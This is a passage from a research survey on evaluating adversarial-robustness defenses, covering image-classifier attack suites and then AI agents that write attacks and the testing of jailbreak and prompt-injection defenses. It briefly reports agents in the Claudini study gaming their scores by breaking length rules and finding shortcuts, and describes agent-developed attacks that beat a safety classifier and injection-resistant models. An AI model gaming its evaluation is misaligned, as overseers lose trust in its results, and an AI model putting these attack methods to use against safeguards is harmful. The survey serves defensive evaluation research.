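The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so finding adversarial examples is harder and takes more computation, and it may fail along with the other attacks. For example, it had little effect on DiffPure.

RobustBench also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, including attacks that outsiders submit. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) lists this figure alongside the AutoAttack result for about twenty leading CIFAR-10 models, mostly as of January 2022. The two figures were identical for about half of these models. The largest gap was 0.15 percentage points, for a model by Carmon and colleagues that scored 59.53% under AutoAttack and 59.38% under the strongest known attack. Nearly all the leading models used some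 form of adversarial training.

Identical figures may only mean that nobody had tried another attack. Liu, Peng and Tang ran their own suite, which a program had assembled from existing attacks, on the ten highest-ranked models, and its results were 0.01 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's. The small difference is reassuring, but their suite uses mostly the same attacks and may miss the same weaknesses. The network of Mądry and colleagues provides better evidence because researchers routinely try out new attacks on it. In 2021, the best attack on record beat the second-best by 0.03 points.

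However, the column depends on volunteers. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks that outsiders submitted, and Croce and colleagues report that too few arrived to keep it up to date. A small gap is therefore good evidence about a type of model that has been attacked often, but very little evidence about a new one.

### Sanity checks from 2019

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several tests that compare an attack's results with those of another run of the same attack or of a weaker one. These tests can expose a faulty attack because certain relations between the results must hold if the attacks work properly.

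One such relation is that accuracy must not rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every image that a smaller one does. Accuracy must also reach zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then swap the image for one from another class. Testers should plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist at large budgets, and it may well be missing some at small ones. The error-correcting defense of section 3, with its accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, would have failed this check.

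White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the model can do anything that one without that knowledge can. If a gradient-free attack or adversarial examples from another model succeed more often, something is wrong with the gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing image by image, since an average can hide a group of images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Similarly, random noise should do worse than any real search, and one-step attacks should do worse than attacks with many steps. Randomized models are an exception, because they often defeat gradient-free attacks as well.

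The third relation is that once a search has finished, doubling the number of steps shouldn't find more adversarial examples. Ensemble Diversity fails this check badly, since its accuracy kept falling as Tramèr and colleagues lengthened the attack. Carlini and colleagues expected white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 to need between 100 and 1,000 steps at the usual perturbation budget, but they knew of a case that needed a million. They considered 100,000 queries normal for a black-box attack. Square Attack needs fewer queries than the attacks they had in mind, but AutoAttack stops it after 5,000, so a tester who sees any effect from it should run it for longer.

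Other items on the list test the attack on models it should be able to break. The attack should succeed against a randomized model once the tester fixes the model's random numbers, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. It should also succeed once the tester removes a model's defensive component. A newly written attack should succeed against defenses already known to be broken, or against a deliberately broken model.

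Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A worthless defense could pass them all, and some of the strongest defenses of the time had not gone through every one. Errors continued after the list was published. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke came out later. They suggest researchers neglected the advice because it is hard to apply systematically.

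### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues replaced some of this judgement with six measurements that a program can take before, during and after a gradient attack:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes (EoT) |
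| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model that the attacker used, but not the full defense | Attack the full defense with a suitable loss |
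| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The last two repairs in the table are the hardest to automate, because someone has to design a new loss.

The team applied the indicators to seven defenses, including six whose evaluations earlier work had shown to be wrong. They measured accuracy on 100 images, first with the original attack, then with two untargeted components of AutoAttack, and finally after making repairs based on the indicators.

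| Defense | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-check detector, one check only | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a distorted output layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
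| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and so did every APGD run that left accuracy well above the figure from the repaired evaluation. For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators stayed active even after the repairs. This warning was correct, since the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy on such networks to 0.16% or less.

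This record looks better than it would on new cases. Pintor and colleagues set the two numerical thresholds by looking at the same defenses, and they had chosen most of those defenses because the causes of failure were already known. The gap for unstable predictions was wide, however, with the two noisy models scoring at least 0.4 and all the others about 0.03 or less. The two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators under ordinary PGD.

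Pintor and colleagues got less clear results when they ran APGD on six further models, five from RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five out of ten images for each of those five, and on all ten for the sixth. They called all six evaluations unreliable but didn't report an attack that lowered any model's robust accuracy.

For the RobustBench models, this was probably a false alarm. For one of them, the model by Carmon and colleagues, the best attack known in January 2022 was only 0.15 points better than AutoAttack. The false alarm may have come from APGD, whose first step is twice the budget. If the budget is very large, that step pushes almost every pixel value to one end of the scale, and the search has to continue from an image that looks nothing like a photograph. A search that stays within 8/255 never gets that far from the original image, so its success doesn't depend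 on the loss there.

The alarm is more believable for the sixth model because its robust accuracy was 90% under both APGD attacks, while the leading model on RobustBench in January 2022 had less than 67%.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators look at how a search behaves. A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a model that certainly has an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call their version the binarization test. For a typical network it works like this:

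1. Take a test image and draw 999 random variants from inside the permitted range. Draw one more at a corner of the range, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget. This is the planted example.
2. Run all the images through the defended network without its last layer, and record the features, the internal values that the last layer would have received.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original and the 999 variants belong to class 0, and the planted example to class 1. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
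4. Attack the modified model with exactly the method that the original evaluation used, and record whether it finds any permitted image in class 1.
5. Repeat for many test images. The share of successes is the attack's score, and 0.95 is the pass mark.

With f\* for the network without its last layer and g for the new layer, the modified model is

h(x) = g(f\*(x)), with h = 0 for the original image and h = 1 for the planted one

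Most of the defense is still in place, including whatever it does to the gradients. An attack that can't find a flaw in this model is unlikely to find one in the real defense.

The test has to be hard enough that an attack is unlikely to pass by luck, so Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack's success rate with that of trying a few hundred random points. They can make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example, which leaves less room for other adversarial examples. On a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, they compared three attacks that left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower, while the strongest (FAB) still found an adversarial example every time.

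If the test is too hard, even a good attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack scores nearly perfectly, then checking that random search does much worse. They don't say how much worse, so the tester has some discretion.

When a defense includes a detector, an attack on it must pass two tests. In the regular test, the planted example gets past the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an example that is also rejected.

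Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. No one had yet broken two of the eleven defenses involved. Sarkar and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of 60.15% for one of them, but their attack scored 0.04 on the test. Their code had let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann's team froze those statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Yang and colleagues had evaluated the other defense, a detector, with an attack that didn't take the detector into account. An attack that also imitated the features of a natural image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

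The test missed two bad evaluations. EMPIR's designers had aimed their attack away from the class the model predicted, when they should have aimed it away from the correct class. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the mistake. The test missed this bug because the modified model always starts with the right answer, so the bug has no effect there. For a defense by Zhang and Wang, random search succeeded on more than three-quarters of the images even with 9,999 variants in step 1, so the test was too easy and could not distinguish a good attack from a poor one.

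Four attacks that broke the defenses they targeted also failed the test, including two components of AutoAttack. Their results still stand, and the low scores only suggest that a better attack would find more adversarial examples. A low score matters most when an attack has not broken the defense, because it is then a reason not to treat the result as evidence of robustness.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error in the proof doesn't make the theorem false, but it removes the reason to believe it. Their experiments can't show how often the test rejects a good evaluation of a robust model, because all thirteen defenses turned out to be weak.

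### The dummy-class defense as a test case

The checks' results can depend heavily on how a tester applies them, as in the case of DUCAT, the defense whose extra "dummy" outputs misled AutoAttack. Nobody seems to have run the full set of checks on DUCAT, so what follows is a prediction based on how the checks work.

Some of these checks would probably have found nothing wrong with DUCAT, which has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop. Square Attack uses the same wrong objective as the rest of the suite, so there is no reason to expect its result to reveal the problem. Doubling the number of steps wouldn't help either if the search stops at "dummy cat" and counts that as a success.

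The attack fools the raw network but not the full defense. The transfer indicator measures this mismatch and should have revealed the problem, but a tester has to treat the two as different models to see it. RobustBench's definition of a classifier, with one output per class, might have helped by accident, because someone would have had to merge the twenty outputs into ten before running the suite, which is the repair that section 4 describes.

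The suite could have passed or failed the binarization test. The test replaces the last layer, which contains the dummy outputs. With an ordinary two-class layer, the suite might pass easily, because the dummy outputs that made its result wrong would be gone. However, Zimmermann and colleagues say that the new layer should use the same mechanism as the old one, which here would mean a dummy for each of the two classes. AutoAttack also needs a change before it can run on any two-class model, because its DLR loss uses the third-largest logit.

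Passing every check therefore rules out particular explanations for an attack's failure, such as vanishing gradients or a search that stopped too soon. The suite's figure is still only an upper bound on the defense's robustness, and none of these studies measures how often a defense that passes every check is broken by a later attack. The figures for adversarial training are trusted mainly because years of attempts to lower them have reduced them by a fraction of a point. A new design has no such history, and it may have a weakness that none of the checks can detect. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the common flaws of the future would not be the ones on their list.

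## Automating the tailoring of attacks

Tailored attacks are strong because someone studies the defense first, but this also makes them harder to repeat than a standardized suite. If software could study the defense, testers might get attacks that are both strong and easy to repeat. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this work, but researchers have since tried two approaches. The first is a program that searches through combinations of known techniques. The second, more recent, is a language-model agent that reads code, writes an attack, runs it and revises it.

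### A search through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts build most tailored attacks from the same few parts. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), tries combinations of these parts on each new defense. (Ye Liu and colleagues published a different tool in 2022 that is also called A³, so a robust accuracy "under A³" can refer to either.)

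For a defense f and an image x, every attack in the search has the form

x′ = s(x, t(f))

Here t changes the network to make it easier to attack, and s is a sequence of attack algorithms that run on the changed network. The tool then tests x′ on the original defense, so a bad choice of t wastes time but can't produce a false success. The search can choose from these parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
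| Change to the network | Remove a layer, or replace its gradient using BPDA with the identity function or one of two small learned networks |
| Attack algorithm | The one-step attack, PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool or NES |
| Settings | Number of steps, restarts, random draws for EoT and so on |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, DLR, the correct class's score alone, or logit matching, each with or without a target class |

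DeepFool is an older attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. NES works much like the finite-difference attack that defeated k-Winners-Take-All.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the search narrows them down in stages:

1. Run APGD-CE with each possible gradient replacement and then with each removable layer taken out. Keep the version of the network that gives the best attack on the real defense.
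2. Take 100 test images and try 64 attack configurations on them. A statistical model proposes each configuration on the basis of the earlier scores.
3. Keep the best 16 configurations and run them on 200 images. Keep the best 4 of those, run them on 400 images, and select the winner.
4. Remove the images that the winner fools and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest, until there are three attacks.
5. Run the three attacks on the whole test set. An image counts as fooled if any of them succeeds.

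A configuration that exceeds a time limit, usually between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, gets the worst possible score. At these settings, the search takes at most a third longer than the time allowed for the final attacks.

The program works by trial and error rather than from a hypothesis about why a defense works, but it scores every trial on the complete defense. This scoring helps against detectors, even though none of the losses refer to the detector's decision. An attack gets credit only for images that the detector accepts, so the search favors attacks that happen to avoid rejection. Against the two-check detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the program chose plain PGD with a simple loss. Yao and colleagues explain that this weak attack avoids the overconfident predictions that the detector checks for.

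### Results on 24 models

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They strengthened AutoAttack by adding BPDA for defenses with unusable gradients, and used AutoAttack's randomized version where appropriate. On ten models, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the other 14, the two results differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

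The table shows robust accuracy for the ten models with large gaps and for five leading models from RobustBench. For detectors, the figures cover only the images the detector accepts.

| Model | Budget | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
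| k-Winners-Take-All | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Two-check detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| Detector by Metzen and colleagues | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, another adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |
| Adversarially trained model with added random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Generative classifier with added random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% |
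| Generative classifier with added gradient masking | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Five leading adversarially trained models | About 8/255 | 57.14% to 62.80% | Within 0.08 points of AutoAttack |

The two largest gaps required more computation than the standard settings allow. With the usual one-second limit, A³ lowered the accuracy of the first k-Winners-Take-All network in the table only to 63.56%. Yao and colleagues then raised the limit to 30 seconds, which gave NES enough time. The search took 26 hours and the final attack took another 38, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues presumably knew a longer limit was worth trying because Tramèr and colleagues had already beaten this kind of defense with a similar attack.

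Against the detector by Stutz and colleagues, A³'s standard sequence of three attacks reduced robust accuracy to 39.54%. Stutz and colleagues had already reduced it to 36.9% with a tailored attack, and to 31.6% by adding black-box attacks. A³ beat both results only when Yao and colleagues let it use eight attacks. For its best gradient attack, the search independently found a loss similar to the one Stutz and colleagues had used.

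Yao and colleagues also tested whether A³ could find a substitute for a known attack. They removed NES from the search, then ran the search on a k-Winners-Take-All network whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0.16%. A³ reduced it to 2.31% and AutoAttack to 5.40%, only about five points behind the tailored attack. If this is the same network, the comparison is cleaner than the one in section 3, which had to use two different networks.

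The choice of attack components made a clear difference on some defenses. Thermometer encoding, for example, kept 18.5% accuracy when BPDA used the identity function but 3.7% when it used the larger learned network. The statistical model mattered less. It beat random search by an average of 1.3 points, and Yao and colleagues considered random search competitive.

### How often AutoAttack falls short

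The study by Yao and colleagues probably gives the best available estimate of how often AutoAttack misses a weakness, because it applies one procedure to many kinds of defense. AutoAttack fell short by at least three points on 10 of 24 models, or 42%, but this figure depends heavily on which models the study included.

Yao and colleagues assembled at least four of the models themselves by adding components to existing networks, and three of these account for large gaps. Three more of the ten are versions of k-Winners-Take-All. Leaving out the four assembled models and counting k-Winners-Take-All once gives this result:

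| Kind of defense | Designs | Gap of at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained models | 5 | 0 |
| All others | 13 | 5 |

The five designs are three detectors, a randomized defense and k-Winners-Take-All. One would expect a fixed suite to do poorly against these kinds of defense.

Most of these gaps would not have changed anyone's opinion of the defense. For example, AutoAttack had already reduced the two-check detector to 6.25%, so the further drop to 3.07% doesn't change the conclusion that it doesn't work. But AutoAttack would have seriously misled a tester on two of the 18 designs. It rated the detector by Stutz and colleagues well above the leading RobustBench models, and an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network 20 points above a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues.

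Even the adjusted figures may be too low. A³'s result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and hand-made attacks beat it on the two-check detector and one of the k-Winners-Take-All networks. Several of the other defenses had less than 6% accuracy left under AutoAttack, so any gap there had to be small. AutoAttack as published, without the added BPDA, would also have done worse on defenses with unusable gradients.

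The rate may also be higher among newer designs. Most of the unusual defenses in the study came out before AutoAttack, so their designers could not have tested against it. Now that the suite is standard, designers presumably abandon many ideas that it breaks. The unusual defenses that are still published with high scores are therefore more likely to be ones that the suite handles badly, such as the dummy-class defense.

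AutoAttack's failure rate depends on the kind of defense. The study supports trusting its scores to within a fraction of a percentage point on ordinary adversarial training. For new kinds of defense, large errors are common enough that a good score needs further testing, but 13 designs are too few to estimate precisely how often they occur.

### Automating the suite instead

Liu, Peng and Tang assembled the suite mentioned in section 5 with a program called AutoAE. It begins with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per step of computation:

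gain = (newly fooled images) / (steps used)

Suppose the attacks on the current list fail on 60 images. One new attack would succeed on 10 of them in 100 steps, and another would succeed on 8 in 40 steps. The first gains 0.1 images per step and the second 0.2, so AutoAE adds the second. It then recalculates the gains, since the two attacks may succeed on many of the same images.

This rule guarantees that, on the model and images used to build the list, the list's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any list of the same length could achieve with the same candidate attacks. The proof relies on diminishing returns, because lengthening the list never increases the number of new images that another attack would fool. The guarantee doesn't extend to other models or to attacks outside the candidates.

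Liu, Peng and Tang used older adversarially trained models to build two lists of attacks, one for each of two ways of measuring the size of a change to an input. They then ran the lists unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. In 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had reported, mostly by hundredths of a percentage point.

AutoAE therefore produces slightly better suites for defenses that AutoAttack already handles well, but doesn't tailor them to the defense under test. All of its candidate attacks rely on gradients, so the suites include no gradient-free attack like Square Attack and would probably do worse than AutoAttack on a defense with masked gradients.

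### Agents that read the defense

Neither program can write a new loss function or find a bug in someone's code, but a language-model agent might do both. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break published image defenses.

The team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the team added 24 implementations from a public course on evaluating robustness, whose designers had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to study.

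An agent receives the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them is less than half of its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the team built an agent that works in four steps:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defense's class probabilities.
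2. Make that function differentiable, so that it gives a usable gradient.
3. Run a one-step attack to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

A later version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025, added stronger models:

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
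| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about the 13%. It also gives the result as 6 of 51, which is 12%, and as 9 of 51 in a caption.)

A model's results on teaching versions of defenses poorly predict its results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

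The agents often failed in the early steps of an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step on 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. So all 11 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successes were among the other 35 defenses.

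The agents also failed when gradients were masked. In one case, an agent replaced the gradient of the whole defense with the gradient of the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but unrelated to the defense. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right repair, and finding it is the part of the work that most needs an expert.

The benchmark's scores don't measure the share of an expert's work that an agent can do. A defense counts as broken when an attack cuts its accuracy by more than half. Good adversarially trained models keep more than half of their accuracy under every known attack, so the highest possible score is below 100%. The scores can also overstate an agent's ability, because a defense that falls to just under half its accuracy counts as broken even if a better attack would reduce that accuracy to zero.

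There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models from 2026. Its results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Real-world success nearly tripled from the weakest to the strongest entry in the table, and models have improved considerably since. The 37% is therefore best treated as a mid-2025 result, and current agents would probably do better.

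### Agents that improve attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) uses agents to write and improve general algorithms for attacking language models in a white-box setting, rather than to attack one defense at a time. Each algorithm searches for a short piece of text that makes the model produce a chosen output.

The agent, in most runs Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It then works in a loop:

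1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Propose a new method and write the code.
3. Run it with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed length of text.
4. Study the result and start again.

A typical run has 100 rounds. The researchers then test the methods on targets that the agent has not seen, so fitting only the practice targets does not improve a method's test results.

In the first experiment, agents developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 unseen harmful requests, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the methods from two separate agent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The two runs differed by only two requests, but they beat the published method by 11 and 13.

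An agent that spends 100 rounds on a problem has an advantage over methods with default settings, so the second experiment included a fairer comparison. Optuna, a standard tuning program, adjusted the settings of 25 published methods, with 100 trials for each. The agents developed their methods on three small models with random targets. The researchers then tested these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a different model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes.

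The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. So the agents achieved more than tuning alone did, although results varied by agent. A method written by GPT-5.5 reached 92%. On the practice task, GLM-5.1's best method did worse than the best tuned one.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a final loss of 0.12 (lower is better) when it started with 33 published methods, but 2.12 when it started with one, even though it could search the internet. Human researchers had thus supplied most of the material, as they had for A³.

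Some agents also improved their scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, the agent exceeded the permitted text length and started each attempt from its previous best answer. This lowered the loss but didn't help on unseen targets. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-target task within eight attempts, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison. If an agent can change the rules of the test, someone has to check that its attack stays within the threat model, as with a person's tailored attack.

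### Agent search as a minimum bar

*Claudini* describes this kind of search as an automated form of tailored attack, and proposes that every new defense should at least withstand it before anyone believes the defense's robustness claims.

That description fits the first experiment better than the second, because the agents that produced the attack on Meta-SecAlign had never seen that model. Their algorithm is closer to a stronger general attack than to a tailored one. Both targets also get their robustness from training. On image classifiers, AutoAttack works well against such defenses and is less effective against detectors, filters and random components. *Claudini*'s experiments don't show that its agents can break those defenses.

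#### Repeating the result

An agent's finished attack is a program, so another laboratory can rerun it. Repeating the search that produced it is harder. The two agent runs against the safeguard model, neither with access to the other's work, produced very different algorithms, though with similar success rates.

A³'s results also vary between runs, though to a lesser degree. Yao and colleagues repeated their search three times on 14 models, and for 11 of them the standard deviation was below 0.2 percentage points. The other three, a randomized defense and two k-Winners-Take-All networks, had standard deviations of up to 0.53 points. The search is least repeatable on the defenses where tailoring matters most, but even there the variation is small compared with the gaps between A³ and AutoAttack.

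If two laboratories each use an agent to attack their own supplier's defense, they can't safely compare the results, because a lower attack success rate may mean a better defense or an unlucky search. The strength of the test also depends on the agent's model, its instructions and its library of known methods, so saying that a defense "survived an agent's attack" means little without those details.

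#### What a failed attack proves

An agent's attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense's robustness. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not complete the first step of the benchmark for 20 of the 51 real defenses.

Different agents also find different attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of multi-round attacks on language-model agents, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A defense that withstands one agent may therefore fail against another, or against a person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested language-model defenses, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

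*APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for language-model agents that use tools, provides an example. Its designers tried an automated attack called AutoDojo and found it hardly more successful than the original, unadapted attacks. They left it out of their reported tests because it put little extra pressure on the defense, and noted that this finding applied only to the attack and model they had tried. Their reading of this weak result is sensible, but under a simple pass-or-fail rule they could have claimed to meet the minimum bar.

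The proposal is still reasonable if passing is treated as only weak evidence of robustness. It would then filter out bad defenses with little effort, as AutoAttack was meant to do. The attacks in the March 2025 benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees, so most designers could afford to run several different agents.

#### Published breaks

Some defenses in AutoAdvExBench already had published breaks, which a model may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues considered this a minor problem in March 2025 because success rates were low and even giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much. Both reasons concern the models of that time. A newer model may make much better use of a paper it remembers, so a higher score could partly reflect memory.

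Whether it matters that an agent has seen published attacks depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to break a particular defense should give the agent every published attack, since a real attacker can read them too. But a benchmark score predicts how well an agent will do on a new defense only if the agent had to find the weakness itself. A fair estimate for new defenses would require testing on ones released after the model's training cutoff and not yet publicly broken. Experts would also have to attack these defenses, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent failed because it was weak or because the defense was robust.

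## Fixed prompt sets and adaptive attackers in language models

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that a language model does something its developer trained it to refuse. A defense can succeed by refusing the request. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker has hidden instructions in data the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. The model has to ignore these instructions and still finish the user's task, so refusing everything doesn't count as a defense.

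Researchers usually test defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection by replaying prompts that worked on earlier models. Many use HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for jailbreaks and AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, for prompt injection. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools, such as email and online banking, and a legitimate user task. It also plants an "injection task" in the data the agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that task. AgentDojo includes ready-made wording for the attacks.

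Replayed prompts are fixed inputs, the weakest of the three kinds of test in section 1. Unlike AutoAttack's inputs, they aren't computed against the defended model, and defenders can train on them. The measured attack success rate is still a valid lower bound on the best possible attacker's rate, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. But the measured success rate can be far below the best attacker's.

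A tester can strengthen such a benchmark without abandoning it, by keeping the tasks and letting an attacker change the wording.

### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, applies this approach to 12 defenses. The team used four families of attacker:

| Attacker | Design | Targets |
|---|---|---|
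| Gradient | Uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words | One jailbreak defense |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model to write attacks, with rewards for progress | Two jailbreak and two prompt-injection defenses |
| Search | Has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts | Eight prompt-injection defenses |
| People | An online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | Prompt-injection defenses, in 40 challenges |

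The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model from *Claudini*'s tests, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while the search attack reached 96%. The rate against Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request the team tried.

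Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures may not be comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose whichever attack they expected to work best. A defense with a rate of 71% may therefore be no better than one with a rate of 96%.

The rates also depend on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without any defense and in 47% with Spotlighting. On this model, the search succeeded at most 81% of the time against each of the seven add-on defenses in that comparison. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

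PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognize injected instructions, held up best among the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71%. However, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it, so some of the apparent robustness may come from blocking useful data.

### Searching and studying the defense

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if it knows how the defense works, and "iterative-adaptive" if it keeps revising its attack in response to the target's behavior. A defense-adaptive attack is a tailored attack in the sense of section 3. An iterative-adaptive attack need not be tailored, since a program that revises its text in the same way against every target works more like an attack suite.

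One defense in *The Attacker Moves Second* allows a comparison of all three kinds of test. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. These are the results with Llama-3.3-70B:

| Attack on MELON | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed wording from AgentDojo | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of the defense | 76% |
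| Search with full knowledge of the defense | 95% |

Most of the increase came from running a general search against the defended system, and studying the defense added another 19 points. This result covers only one defense on one model, but it suggests that replaying old prompts misses much of what even an untailored test could find.

### A smaller gap in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller effect in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo with five fixed and six adaptive attacks, and recorded the success rate of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each defense. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

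The choice of defenses explains little of the difference between the two studies, because all seven also appear in Nasr and colleagues' study. The table compares results for the six defenses that both tested on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues used one fixed attack and their search, while the columns for He and colleagues show the highest rate for each kind of attack.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive |
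|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% (own 70B model) | 96% (own 70B model) | 4.5% | 25.0% |

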